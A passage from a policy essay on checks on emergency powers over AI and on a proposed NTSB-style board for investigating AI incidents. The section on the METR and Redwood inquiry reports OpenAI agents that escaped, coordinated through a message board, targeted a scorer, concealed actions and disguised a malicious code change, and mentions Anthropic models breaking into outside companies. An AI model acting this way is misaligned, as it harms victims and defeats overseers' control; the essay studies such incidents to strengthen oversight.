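*The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman, 2004) proposes that emergency powers expire unless a growing share of the legislature votes to keep them. The executive could act alone for one week, or two if the legislature was not in session. A simple majority could then extend the emergency for two or three months. The next two months would require 60% of the votes, the two months after that 70%, and every later extension 80%. Ackerman expects few emergencies to keep 80% support for long, and he thinks a president who knows this will use the powers more cautiously from the start.

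He also wants legislators to have the facts before they vote. Parties opposed to the president would hold most of the seats on the oversight committees, which would have immediate access to all documents. The opposing parties would nominate three candidates for chair, and the legislature's majority would choose one of them.

The main risk of the scheme is that a small minority could end a measure the country still needs. At the 80% stage, 21 of the 100 senators could do this, and a developer whose model the government had suspended would need to persuade only them. Ackerman argues that support would hold up if terrorists struck repeatedly. That is less reassuring for AI, since hidden copies of a model could stay inactive for months while support for the order fell. Because he designed the rising thresholds for a regime that detains hundreds or thousands of people without the usual evidence,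 and suspending a product is less serious, Congress could reasonably stop raising the threshold at a simple majority or 60%.

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule would leave more to the executive. *Accommodating Emergencies* (Posner and Vermeule, 2003) criticises the "strict" view that constitutional rules should stay the same in an emergency. Posner's later essay supports deference on the grounds that the executive can act quickly and secretly and has trained specialists, while judges lack the information and legislators lack the time. It adds that presidents have to face voters, who can see whether attacks continue even if the methods of preventing them stay secret.

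The American Conservative objects that presidents have often exploited emergencies for bad ends, citing the internment of Japanese Americans during the Second World War. The Supreme Court deferred to the government in 1944, but in the 1980s judges threw out several related convictions after researchers found that government lawyers had withheld evidence contradicting the claim of military necessity. The Brennan Center's *Foolish Deference* adds that executive policy is seldom so efficient that outside criticism could only make it worse.

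Elections are a poor check on emergency powers when voters can't tell success from a false alarm. If payment systems stay up for a year after an AI shutdown order, the order may have prevented a second failure, or there may have been no copies of the AI left to cause one. This uncertainty weakens a reply open to Posner, that elections punish a president who fails to protect the public.

Posner also concedes in a footnote that the case for deference would be weaker after another al-Qaeda attack, because the government knew more about the group than it had in 2001. By the same reasoning, the Secretary of Commerce should get a good deal of deference on the first night of a runaway AI incident and much less nine months later. Deference at the start is therefore compatible with stricter approval at each renewal, and the two theories conflict less than they seem to.

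Posner has little faith in checks inside the executive branch. In 2011, the head of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel told President Obama that continuing the American military presence in Libya would violate the War Powers Act, and Obama relied on other lawyers who disagreed. The FRONTIER Act requires the Secretary to consult an Under Secretary, which would probably restrain a determined Secretary even less than the Office's advice restrained Obama.

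Gross, in *Chaos and Rules*, fears that emergency laws gradually become ordinary ones, so he would keep the normal rules and accept that officials may sometimes break them. An official who does so must admit it openly, and the public then decides whether to punish or approve, for example through an act of Congress that grants immunity. Since the official can't be sure of approval, breaking the law stays risky. In 1861, Abraham Lincoln enlarged the army without authority from Congress and then asked Congress for approval, which it gave that August.

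This theory is most useful where the law has a gap. In the payments case, an official might have to tell the owners of the affected computing centres, "I have no power to order this, but please do it, and I'll answer for it." The owners can refuse. If they agree, their customers might sue them, and a promise of later approval may not persuade them to take that risk. Gross's approach allows for compensation even when the public approves of what the official did, but Congress would have to protect the owners as well as the official.

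His approach also depends on officials being candid. The public can't judge an official's conduct if the reasons for it are classified, and an unscrupulous official may deny having broken the law.

### How American limits have performed

Congress passed the National Emergencies Act of 1976 in response to the Senate committee's findings. Under the act, the president has to declare an emergency publicly and renew it each year or it expires. The act doesn't define an emergency. A declaration can give the president access to about 150 legal powers, according to WBHM's *Trump is invoking emergency powers at a record rate*.

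The number of emergencies has since grown from four to 48 (The Preamble, *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting*). The oldest, which concerns Iran, dates from November 1979, and the president continued it again in November 2025 (Brennan Center, *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*, 2026). Four presidents renewed the emergency declared after September 11 a total of 23 times between 2002 and 2024 (U.S. Code, notes to *Declaration of national emergency by President*). The count of 48 overstates the abuse, because most of these emergencies support economic sanctions that Congress broadly accepts. But the repeated renewals show that an expiry date achieves little when the person who holds the power can also renew it.

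The National Emergencies Act originally let Congress end an emergency by a resolution of both houses, which the president couldn't veto. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), a case about a deportation, the Supreme Court ruled that any measure with legal force has to pass both houses and go to the president for signature or veto. Congress amended the act in 1985 to comply.

In 2019, both houses voted to end President Trump's emergency at the southern border, but Trump vetoed the resolution. The House then voted 248 to 181 to override him, 38 votes short of two-thirds. Both that emergency and the Covid emergency ended with the sitting president's agreement. President Biden terminated the first on taking office and signed a resolution ending the second in 2023.

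Justice Neil Gorsuch has warned that delegated power is hard to take back. Amar (2026) explains in *The future of the Major Questions Doctrine* that the president both receives the power and can veto a bill to retrieve it. If every senator votes, 34 can sustain a veto and so keep an emergency going.

Ackerman's scheme largely avoids the problem because the power lapses unless Congress acts. The president would still have to sign a law extending it, but a president who wants the extension will sign. Congress could write a similar rule into the FRONTIER Act, requiring congressional approval for the Secretary's 90-day renewals. A later Congress could repeal that requirement, but it would have to do so openly.

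Courts have sometimes stopped a president from using emergency powers. In 1952, President Truman seized the country's steel mills during a labour dispute, and the Supreme Court ruled against him 55 days later. *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) quotes Justice Robert Jackson's warning in that case that emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies".

The Court took much longer to rule on tariffs. President Trump announced tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act on February 1, 2025, and the Court ruled them unlawful 384 days later, on February 20, 2026. Lower courts had reached the same result but paused their decisions, so the tariffs stayed in force. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Justice Gorsuch's Campy Concurrence* (2026) complains that the justices took about five months to produce seven opinions while the government collected the tariffs every day.

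The ruling was also narrow. The Court decided that a power to "regulate" imports does not include a power to tax them, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) explains. The Court did not decide whether the trade deficit was an emergency. Judges are more confident interpreting a statute than assessing how serious a threat is. The tariff case would give little help to a developer challenging an order under section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, because section 8 expressly allows the government to suspend a model.

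Congress's limits on the Federal Reserve have a better record. In September 2008, the Fed used its emergency powers to lend $85 billion to one insurance company, AIG. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 stopped it from designing such loans for a single failing firm. Emergency programmes must now be open to a broad group of solvent borrowers, which the Fed's own rule defines as five or more. The Treasury secretary must approve each programme in advance, and the Fed must report to Congress within seven days. The Fed can ask to keep details confidential, but the senior members of both parties on the relevant committees still receive them.

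These limits did not prevent quick action. In March 2023, the Fed created a lending programme for banks the same weekend the government guaranteed Silicon Valley Bank's deposits. The Treasury secretary can also end a programme by refusing to approve its extension. In late 2020, Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin let several pandemic programmes expire, although the Fed wanted to keep them. The officials who led the 2008 response, including Ben Bernanke, have argued that Congress restricted the Fed too much and that the next crisis may require a loan to one firm.

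An AI law could adopt the requirements for a second signature and a confidential report to both parties. It couldn't adopt the rule against singling out one firm, because an emergency order will usually concern one company's model. Without that rule, favouritism is harder to prevent.

### When an official should act and does not

Most limits on emergency power assume an official who is too eager to use it, but officials can also be too reluctant. In the payments case, the Secretary might hear at hour 6 that the threat has a 20% chance of being real and decline to sign. Closing the computing centres would cause $2 billion of visible damage to firms that would know the Secretary was responsible, while the losses from waiting would come later and look like the developer's fault.

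American courts offer little help when an agency fails to act. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that judges should normally not review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. In 2004 it added that a court can order an agency to take an overdue action only if the law specifically requires that action. If a statute says that the Secretary "may" suspend a model, a judge cannot order the Secretary to do so. Even a successful case can take years. Environmental groups petitioned the Environmental Protection Agency in 1999 to regulate greenhouse gases from cars, the agency refused in 2003, and the Supreme Court found its reasons inadequate in 2007.

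Congress would therefore have to write a remedy into the law. Three options would work at different speeds:

| Remedy | What it would change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to decide by a deadline | The Secretary must say yes or no within, say, four hours of a formal warning | An unsure official may refuse just to meet the deadline |
| Written reasons for refusal | The Secretary must record the estimated probability, the preventable loss and the cost of acting | Lawyers may turn the reasons into a standard form |
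| Automatic referral to the legislature | Congress learns of every refusal and can hold hearings or pass a law | Far too slow for the first day |

On the earlier figures, a four-hour deadline would limit the expected cost of indecision to $400 million. A 24-hour deadline would be almost useless, since closing the centres is worthwhile only for about the first ten hours. If the Secretary misses the deadline, the decision should pass automatically to a deputy.

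Written reasons have a partial precedent in nuclear safety. When the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent federal body, makes a recommendation, the Energy Secretary must publicly accept or reject it, normally within 45 days. In an AI emergency, one page of reasons would be enough if it included the numbers. Referral to Congress is better suited to dangers that build up over weeks, such as repeated escapes from a developer's test environment. It should go to members of both parties so that the president's allies can't quietly ignore it.

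A record of the numbers would also protect officials who make reasonable decisions. Suppose a Secretary correctly rejects ten separate warnings, each with a 10% chance of being real, because the threshold for acting is 13%. The chance that at least one is real is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The Secretary will probably face an angry hearing despite having followed the rule every time. Congress should ask whether the 10% estimates were reasonable given what the Secretary knew. If it punishes every bad outcome, future Secretaries will shut down models on very weak evidence.

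### The payments case: an order renewed three times

Now suppose the Secretary suspends the developer's model and renews the order three times, saying that copies may survive on outside machines. The evidence comes from intelligence intercepts and stays classified. A rival company takes over most of the developer's customers. Under the FRONTIER Act's timetable, the order could last up to 405 days, including the provisional stage.

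If the developer went to court, a judge could examine some parts of the decision closely and others hardly at all:

| Question | What a court could do |
|---|---|
| Does the law allow this kind of order against this company? | Decide for itself |
| Did the Secretary hold the required hearing and make new findings for each renewal? | Decide for itself, and set the order aside if not |
| Do the reasons fit the evidence? | Check them, but usually defer on technical points |
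| Is the classified evidence reliable? | Read it in private, without hearing the company's response to it |
| Did the Secretary want to help the rival? | Intervene only if there is strong evidence of a false motive |
| Is the remaining risk worth the cost of the order? | Very little, unless the Secretary's answer is irrational |

The company would have some right to see the case against it. President Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to sell wind farm projects near a naval site. In 2014, a federal appeals court held that Ralls was entitled to see and answer the unclassified evidence, but not the classified evidence. Britain goes somewhat further in certain national security cases by appointing lawyers with security clearance to challenge secret evidence on behalf of a party that isn't allowed to see it. After reading the evidence, these lawyers generally can't discuss it with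 that party. An engineer with clearance could help such a lawyer test a claim about surviving copies of the AI.

The rival's profits alone would not make the order unlawful, since any suspension helps competitors. A court could intervene if the Secretary had given a false reason. In 2019, the Supreme Court blocked a citizenship question on the census because the Commerce Secretary's explanation for it appeared contrived. That case depended on internal documents, but here the most revealing ones might be classified. Federal law makes it a crime for a Secretary to take part in a decision that affects the Secretary's financial interests, or those of a spouse or minor child. It doesn't cover the holdings of adult children. Congress could require a wider disclosure before each renewal and give the decision to another official if there was a conflict.

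The strongest check on the renewals may be to ask what investigators have found since the last one. Suppose the Secretary first believes there is a 60% chance that copies remain, and that a 90-day search would find them half the time if they existed. If the search finds nothing, the chance falls to

(0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4) = 43%.

The chance falls to 27% after a second fruitless search and 16% after a third. If the threshold for keeping the order were still 13%, the third renewal would be barely justified and a fourth would not be, because another failed search would lower the chance to 9%. The threshold might well have changed by then, but the original intercepts can't justify every renewal by themselves. A judge could insist on seeing the search results without learning how the intelligence agencies obtained their first evidence.

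Congress is better placed than a judge to decide whether a 16% risk justifies the order. On a version of Ackerman's committee, members from outside the president's party could read the intercepts and question the people who ran the searches. Each renewal could then go to a vote, and the order would lapse if the vote failed. Otherwise, the developer would have to rely mainly on the courts. If they took as long as they did over the tariffs, the final ruling would come three weeks before the order expired.

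## A permanent board to investigate AI incidents

Each renewal of an emergency order should depend on what investigators have found since the last one, but the United States has no public body whose job is to investigate AI incidents. A permanent board could do that work through safety investigations, which look for the causes of an incident to prevent a repeat and do not decide guilt or damages. Aviation has relied on such investigations for decades, and most proposals for an AI board start from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which conducts them in the United States.

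### Finding causes without assigning blame

A claimant's lawyer may question an engineer to find out whether she was careless. A safety investigator may ask her the same question to learn why her decision seemed reasonable to her, since the next person with the same information will probably decide the same way.

On June 27, OpenAI's on-call staff advised letting the run continue. A court could find them careless and stop there, but a safety investigator would go on to ask what the alert displayed, how many harmless alerts the staff had seen that month, who had the authority to stop an expensive run, and whether anyone had told the staff about the similar events in May. If these conditions led to the advice, replacing the staff would not fix the problem.

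Engineers are more willing to talk to investigators who don't assign blame, and the findings are better too. Most serious accidents have several causes, but an investigator who had to prove fault would tend to focus on the one failure that is easiest to blame on somebody. The international rules for air accidents therefore make prevention the sole purpose of an investigation and rule out apportioning blame or liability.

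The rule does not grant immunity, because prosecutors, regulators and claimants can run their own inquiries at the same time, with their own interviews. A report can also still harm a company, since readers will take a finding that its monitoring failed as blame, regardless of the statute. In the payments case, the developer's lawyers would therefore dispute the report's wording line by line.

The record in aviation is encouraging. American airlines went almost 16 years, from February 2009 to January 2025, without a crash that killed more than one passenger. But better engines, training and regulation also contributed, and nobody can say how much of the improvement came from no-blame investigations.

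### How the NTSB works

Congress created the NTSB in 1967 inside the Department of Transportation, and in 1974 took it out and made it an independent agency, a step that OODA Loop, a website on security and technology, holds up as a model for cybersecurity. The department also regulated airlines, so a board inside it might have had to criticise its own superiors. The NTSB has five members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, and no more than three may belong to one party. About 400 staff do the work, which follows a fixed order after a crash:

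1. **Notice.** The airline must tell the board immediately. Specialists on a duty roster can set off within about two hours.
2. **Preservation.** The airline must keep the wreckage, the recorders and its own records until the board takes custody or releases them. It may disturb the wreckage only to rescue people, protect the public or prevent further damage.
3. **Subpoena.** The board can demand documents and testimony, and can ask a federal court to enforce the demand.
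4. **Parties.** The investigator in charge invites organisations with useful technical knowledge to help gather facts. These usually include the airline, the manufacturers and the pilots' union. Lawyers and insurers may not take part.
5. **Probable cause.** The staff analyse the facts without the parties, who may submit their own proposed findings. The members then vote on the probable cause, often between one and two years after the crash.
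6. **Recommendations.** The board can't order anyone to change anything. The Secretary of Transportation must reply within 90 days to recommendations addressed to the department and give reasons for any refusal.

Federal law bars the use of any part of the board's report in a lawsuit for damages. The board's rules treat the factual reports that individual investigators write as separate from its own report, so claimants can use them, including any flight recorder data they contain. Claimants can also question investigators about what they observed, but not about their opinions.

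A similar rule would ease the conflict between investigation and liability in the payments case. Banks seeking compensation could use the logs and test settings that an AI board had collected instead of reconstructing the whole event themselves, but they would still have to prove fault in court. The developer's engineers would have less protection than under full confidentiality, because a factual report might include what they told investigators.

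In aviation, the FBI takes over the lead from the board if the Attorney General, after consulting the board's chair, decides that somebody may have caused a crash deliberately. This rule is harder to apply to an AI incident. Hugging Face, for example, could not tell at first whether it was dealing with a criminal or a runaway system. The board and the FBI would both have to secure the same evidence from the first day and decide later which of them leads.

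### What manufacturers contribute and what they may withhold

The board invites manufacturers to take part in investigations because its own staff can't know every aircraft in detail. A manufacturer's engineers can explain a part within hours and can start correcting a fault before the board has finished. But the manufacturer also has the most to lose from the findings.

The crash of TWA flight 800 is the best-known example. The aircraft, a Boeing 747, exploded shortly after leaving New York on July 17, 1996, killing all 230 people on board. The board concluded that vapour in the centre fuel tank had ignited. Air-conditioning units under the tank had helped to heat the fuel, which made the vapour easier to ignite. In 1980, Boeing had studied overheating in the centre fuel tank of a military 747 for the US Air Force. Boeing was a party to the investigation from the start, but the board did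 not get the study until 1999. Boeing called the delay an oversight. Even if it was, the board had worked for nearly three years without a directly relevant study, and a subpoena is of limited use when investigators don't know what to ask for.

RAND examined the party system in *Safety in the Skies*, a 2000 study commissioned by the board. It found that the prospect of enormous lawsuits gave the parties a reason to protect themselves during an investigation, and it advised the board to make more use of independent experts from universities and government laboratories. It did not recommend abolishing the system, since the board needed the parties' knowledge.

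An AI board would depend on the company even more than air-crash investigators depend on the manufacturer. Many people outside the manufacturer understand an airliner, because regulators certify its design and airlines and mechanics work on the aircraft. But only one company's staff may know how it trained an unreleased model, and an outsider can't work that out by examining the damage.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

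The United States has tried to adapt the NTSB model to computer security. The Department of Homeland Security set up the Cyber Safety Review Board in February 2022 under an executive order by President Biden. Its roughly 15 members were officials and security executives who kept their regular jobs. The board could not issue subpoenas and relied on companies to cooperate. In 2023 the department asked Congress to give the board subpoena power, but Congress did not grant it.

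The board's most important report, published in April 2024, examined how hackers linked to China had used a stolen Microsoft signing key to enter the email accounts of senior American officials, including the Commerce Secretary. The board found that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and called its security culture inadequate. In September 2023, Microsoft had published an explanation of how the hackers probably got the key. It later failed to find evidence for this explanation, but did not correct it until March 2024, after repeated questions from the board.

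So a board without subpoena power can produce a severe and useful report. But Microsoft sells a lot of software to the government and had a lot to lose by refusing to talk. The company in the payments case, already facing bankruptcy, might refuse because it felt it had no goodwill left to protect.

The members' other jobs also created conflicts of interest. The board's deputy chair, a Google executive, stood aside from the Microsoft review because the two companies compete. In an investigation of an AI incident, several members with relevant knowledge might have to stand aside at once.

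On January 20, 2025, the day President Trump took office, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including this board. The board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese espionage campaign inside American telephone companies, and never completed the review.

### Independence after 2025

The next president can sign an order abolishing a body that was created by executive order. If Congress had established the Cyber Safety Review Board by statute, the Department of Homeland Security could not lawfully have abolished it.

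A statute gives less protection to the people who serve on a board. By law, the president may remove an NTSB member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, yet President Trump dismissed the vice chair, Alvin Brown, in May 2025. The Supreme Court weakened such protections in its 2026 ruling on a dismissed member of the Federal Trade Commission. Members of an investigative board could argue that their case is different because they neither regulate nor punish anyone. That argument is reasonable, but Congress would be unwise to design a board that works only if judges accept it.

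Congress could add safeguards that don't depend on anyone's job being secure:

- The statute would require an investigation whenever an incident met its trigger, so no official would have to choose to open one.
- A career investigator would control the collection of evidence, and board members could not stop it.
- The staff would publish a factual report by a fixed date, even if dismissals had left the board without enough members to vote.
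- Senior members of both parties in Congress would receive a list of the evidence collected, so that a later gap would be noticeable.

A president could still fire the whole board and appoint loyal replacements, who might vote for a weak statement of cause, but the public would at least have the facts to challenge it. The board's funding would also be vulnerable. In 2025 the Trump administration proposed closing the Chemical Safety Board by ending its funding, even though that board has its own statute.

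The board could instead sit in the legislative branch, alongside the Government Accountability Office, whose head the president can't dismiss. But congressional leaders could then put pressure on the board, and courts might limit the powers that Congress can give to a body it controls.

### How METR and Redwood examined the Hugging Face breach

The most thorough outside inquiry into a runaway AI incident so far depended on an invitation. On July 29, 2026, METR and Redwood Research agreed with OpenAI on seven questions. Six covered which models took part, what instructions the agents received, what the agents did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions and how they worked together. The seventh, which OpenAI requested, was whether the test itself had contributed to the misconduct.

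The agreement left out much of what a safety investigator would normally start with. It excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its internal investigation, its planned repairs and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded the events of May and the attacks on OpenAI's own systems after July 13. The staff's advice of June 27 fell within the agreed dates, but its merits were excluded because they concerned safeguards.

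Wijk and colleagues expected to spend two days at OpenAI. They began with about 285 agent transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, and complained that the set was incomplete. OpenAI invited them back twice. On the last visit it supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had touched the main message board. To check this set, the team took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their data had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, but they had no direct access to the company's systems and had to request each dataset.

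OpenAI could remove any non-public information before publication. It allowed 30 quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and cut some details of how it had trained and used the research model. In return, the team could disclose these terms and state at the top of the report whether any important cuts remained unexplained, and it wrote that none did.

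METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. Wijk and colleagues also knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They acknowledge that this concern affected some of their decisions in drafting, editing and negotiating the cuts, but they stand by their conclusions. An investigator with subpoena power would not have this concern, because it would not depend on companies to invite it in.

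Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process), so the team had AI agents read most of them. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. The researchers warned that relying on these agents could weaken the inquiry, Perrigo (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*. One agent missed a large part of the data for a chart, and another invented differences between two datasets. A third described an attacker's malicious code change without making clear that its harmless-looking label was deceptive. Wijk told reporters that the AI analysis was "very credulous", according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. The team saw no sign that the analysis agents had deliberately lied but could not rule it out.

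Even so, the team learned a lot about how the attackers organised themselves. One agent, which called itself PHASEONE followed by a number, became a coordinator and sent roughly 10% of the task assignments on the board while it was active. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments to gain information for the others. An analysis agent classified 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It detected an interest in the scorer in 97 and an interest in solutions or other agents' records in 89. The team had no time to check these classifications in detail.

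The agreed scope did not let the team pursue a possible reason why so many agents followed instructions from strangers. A researcher told the team that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate with one another in certain cases. If that training was the cause, a company could do something about it.

Reactions to this arrangement differed. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, called the limits of the investigation "terrifying". The Indian Express emphasised that OpenAI had dictated the terms. But Wijk and colleagues praised the company for bringing outsiders into a live investigation and giving them more data when they asked, and called this a strong precedent. OpenAI did more than any law required, and the next company could choose to do less. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports that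 OpenAI admitted that early signs "could have triggered an earlier response", but no outsider could test how early or how clear those signs were.

Anthropic's experience shows that investigators depend on a company's goodwill even before an inquiry begins. Its models broke into three outside companies after a contractor mistakenly connected a test environment to the internet. Anthropic found out months later, when OpenAI's announcement led it to search its records. An article in Fortune (2026) points out that nothing guarantees a company will disclose the next such incident.

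### Proposals for an AI board

Before the breach, Dixon and Frase (2024), of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, had proposed an independent agency to investigate the root causes of significant AI incidents and recommend improvements. Their paper, *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, compared reporting systems in health care, transport and cybersecurity. Voluntary reporting in American health care had missed incidents and produced data that nobody could compare. In transport, boards investigated serious events and used what they learned about the causes to develop safety measures.

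Dixon and Frase therefore wanted the agency to work alongside mandatory reporting by companies, voluntary reporting by other organisations and reporting by the public. Even a board with subpoena power can't investigate an incident it hasn't heard about. Reports of minor incidents can also help it choose cases. A harmless escape route reported by five developers may deserve an investigation more than one spectacular failure that nobody could repeat.

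Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI made a more specific proposal in the Guardian in September 2026 (quoted at length in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*). They argue that no government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the technical facts of the Hugging Face breach. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony, employ its own experts and work with outside groups such as METR. To protect developers, investigations would open only when clear triggers are met and would stay "bound to the incident". The law would protect certain confidential information, and one agency would have priority so that companies would not face overlapping inquiries.

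These limits are reasonable, but Congress would need to define "the incident" carefully. If it meant only the intrusion of July 11 to 13, investigators could not examine the agents' training, the May message boards or the June alert. The law would then restrict investigations to roughly the scope that OpenAI negotiated. Congress could instead let the board investigate anything that contributed to the harm, and require it to explain in writing why each request was relevant.

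It is sensible to give the board first access to perishable evidence, but its priority should not prevent prosecutors or regulators from investigating at all. That would make a no-blame inquiry a way to shield people from blame, which the NTSB has never been.

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, gives no official the power to open an inquiry into the causes of an incident and summon the engineers who were on duty. The AI Kill Switch Act provides for inspections, but only to check compliance with a shutdown order. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, told The Indian Express that he could not be sure whether the breach was unprecedented, because reporting was still voluntary. Mandatory reports would be more useful for settling that question than for explaining causes, since companies would be reporting on their own conduct.

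If Congress adds a board to the bill, it should not put the board under the Commerce Secretary. The Commerce Department would license the assessors, receive the warnings and decide on emergency orders, so after a serious incident the board would have to investigate whether its own parent department had done these things well. Congress separated the NTSB from the Transportation Department to avoid the same problem.

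Another version of Ortega's proposal, *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025), would give government a stronger role by having the agency that receives incident reports also help change a developer's safety and security procedures. That could produce faster repairs than recommendations do. It would also make engineers more guarded, because the person asking about a weakness could impose an expensive remedy. A board could instead publish recommendations and leave the decision to a regulator, who would have to accept or reject each one by a deadline.

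A state could start investigating AI incidents without waiting for Congress. According to StateScoop's *Should states treat AI incidents like aviation accidents, and investigate?*, the Aspen Policy Academy, a policy training programme, published a framework in March 2026 for Utah officials to investigate AI errors and harms. A state office might be able to handle a chatbot that gave people wrong advice about benefits, but it would struggle with a case like the Hugging Face breach, where the evidence consisted of more than a thousand enormous transcripts in another state.

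### The evidence an investigator must secure

Five kinds of evidence matter in most cases, and the developer doesn't hold all of it:

| Evidence | What an investigator can learn from it | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Which commands an agent ran, where and when | The developer, cloud providers, victims and any service the agent passed through |
| Model versions | Whether the same model misbehaves again under similar conditions | The developer, its cloud provider and anyone with an escaped copy |
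| Reasoning records, the text a model writes while working on a task | What an agent seemed to be trying to do | Usually only the developer |
| Training and test settings | What the developer rewarded, which filters were off and whether the task was possible | The developer and the authors of the test |
| Staff messages | What people knew and who decided to continue | The developer, its messaging provider, employees and outside lawyers |

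The investigator should send preservation orders to all these holders in the first hour or two, because servers routinely overwrite logs and test environments reset themselves, destroying evidence. Preserving a model need not delay a shutdown, since a company can keep an encrypted copy without running it. OpenAI kept its research model this way. A board would need the right to have such a model run again under guard, which the outside team did not have.

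Investigators can check the developer's logs against copies from victims and cloud providers. This helps even if the developer is honest, because a log is much better evidence if the agents it describes could not have edited it. By July 19, agents had gained administrator access to a group of machines that ran the package store, and OpenAI copied the message board only the next day. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents had altered the messages in any important way, but they could not rule it out.

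The transcripts also lacked a time for each action. The team estimated the times and compared its method with exact times that OpenAI retrieved for only 20 actions. The law requires airliners to carry recorders. Congress could likewise require frontier developers to time-stamp each action of an internal agent, store the record on a separate system and keep it for, say, a year. The volume of old records OpenAI had to search after the Medicare breach suggests that storage would be a real expense.

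Investigators should be more cautious with records of an agent's reasoning than with records of its commands. The written reasoning is often the best clue to the agent's aim, but it may not match what produced the agent's behaviour. Investigators should treat it more like a witness statement than a flight recorder and compare it with what the agent did.

In the payments case, evidence could also disappear through bankruptcy. The company may fail long before the board issues its final report, and its creditors would want to sell the servers and lay off the engineers. By then, the board would need to hold copies of the evidence and have the right to question former employees.

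### Three objections

Sceptics can point out that an AI incident, unlike an air crash, leaves no wreckage, and that the product may change the following week. Carnegie Mellon University (2026), in slides for a government workshop on AI incidents, adds that failures depend heavily on the setting in which a system runs, that they can originate at many points in its life, and that their causes are hard to infer from its behaviour.

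These differences limit what investigators can conclude, but one helps them, because they can run the same model many times, whereas they cannot repeat an airliner's crash. If a model misbehaves in 1% of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which reaches 95% at about 300 runs. They could then change one condition at a time, for example by replacing the impossible tasks with possible ones. The method is weaker for a breach in which some 1,200 agents influenced one another, because no rerun would reproduce the same sequence of messages.

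A useful recommendation may not require a complete explanation. The NTSB never determined with certainty what ignited the fuel vapour on TWA 800, but within five months of the crash it had recommended ways to make the vapour less flammable, which would help whatever the source of ignition. A board could likewise have recommended separate package stores for separate agents without understanding why a model sought out other agents. The aviation regulator did not issue its main rule on fuel-tank vapour until 2008, which would be too slow for models that companies replace every few months. An AI board would have to publish urgent recommendations within weeks and expect some of them to be wrong.

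Secrecy is a more serious objection, since developers will invoke trade secrets and officials will classify anything related to national security. But a board can see much more than it publishes. The NTSB listens to cockpit recordings that it is not allowed to release, and publishes only the relevant parts of a transcript. It can also disclose trade secrets when safety requires it, after giving the company a chance to object. Under a similar rule, an AI developer could ask for material to be removed, but the board would decide. The METR and Redwood report contained a great deal that embarrassed OpenAI, even though the company controlled what was removed.

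Classification is harder to overcome. A board could put secret findings in an annex for members of both parties in Congress and publish the rest, but an administration that wanted to suppress a report could classify its central facts. Congress might require the board to state publicly how many findings it had withheld and whether they changed its conclusion about the cause, much like the statement at the top of the METR and Redwood report. Readers would then at least know how much to trust the published findings.

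The last objection is that most people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them, own shares in those companies or hope to work there. Aviation has a milder version of this problem, and RAND's advice applies here too. As on an emergency council, the developer's engineers can supply facts and then leave, while permanent staff and academics assess what the engineers said. The board would have to pay well, require its staff to sell their shares in AI companies, and bar them for a year or two from joining a company they had investigated. Those restrictions would reduce the number of people willing to serve, so the board would probably begin with a few dozen specialists and borrow others under contract.

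The board would also need computing power that no developer could switch off. The team at OpenAI used about $67,000 worth a day. At that rate, 100 days of analysis would cost $6.7 million, about 5% of the NTSB's annual budget of roughly $140 million. Choosing a model for the analysis is harder than paying for it. Using the developer's own model risks the credulity that Wijk described, and using a competitor's service would give the evidence to a rival. An open model on the board's own machines avoids both problems, as Hugging Face's staff found in July, but it may be less capable than the system under investigation.

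## Public inquiries and legislative investigations

A permanent board could explain why a model escaped and how its developer missed the warnings. It would be less suited to judging a Secretary who declined to sign an emergency order, or a Congress that never decided who should be called first. Governments often give such questions to a public inquiry, a temporary body that establishes the facts of one event and reports publicly.

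A public inquiry can question ministers and regulators about their decisions. The NTSB, by contrast, criticises the aviation regulator but doesn't judge whether a president chose the right policy. An inquiry can also hear from victims, such as shopkeepers who couldn't pay their staff during the payments failure, and consider whether the country should have let a company run such a model internally without a licence.

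A legislature can also investigate through its own committees. These already exist, so they can start within days, but their members have many other duties and an election can change who runs them.

### Six inquiries and their results

| Inquiry | Who appointed it | Power to compel | Length | Cost | What became of the recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island nuclear accident, 1979 | President Carter | Yes, by a resolution of Congress | 6 months | A few million dollars | The industry created a body to inspect plants and improve training; the regulator kept its five-member board, which the inquiry wanted to replace with a single head |
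| Challenger space shuttle, 1986 | President Reagan | No | 4 months | Unclear, since NASA and the Navy did much of the expensive work | NASA redesigned the faulty booster joint, but investigators found similar management failures after it lost a second shuttle in 2003 |
| September 11 attacks | Congressional leaders; the president chose the chair | Yes | 20 months | About $15 million | Congress created a Director of National Intelligence but left most of its own committee structure alone |
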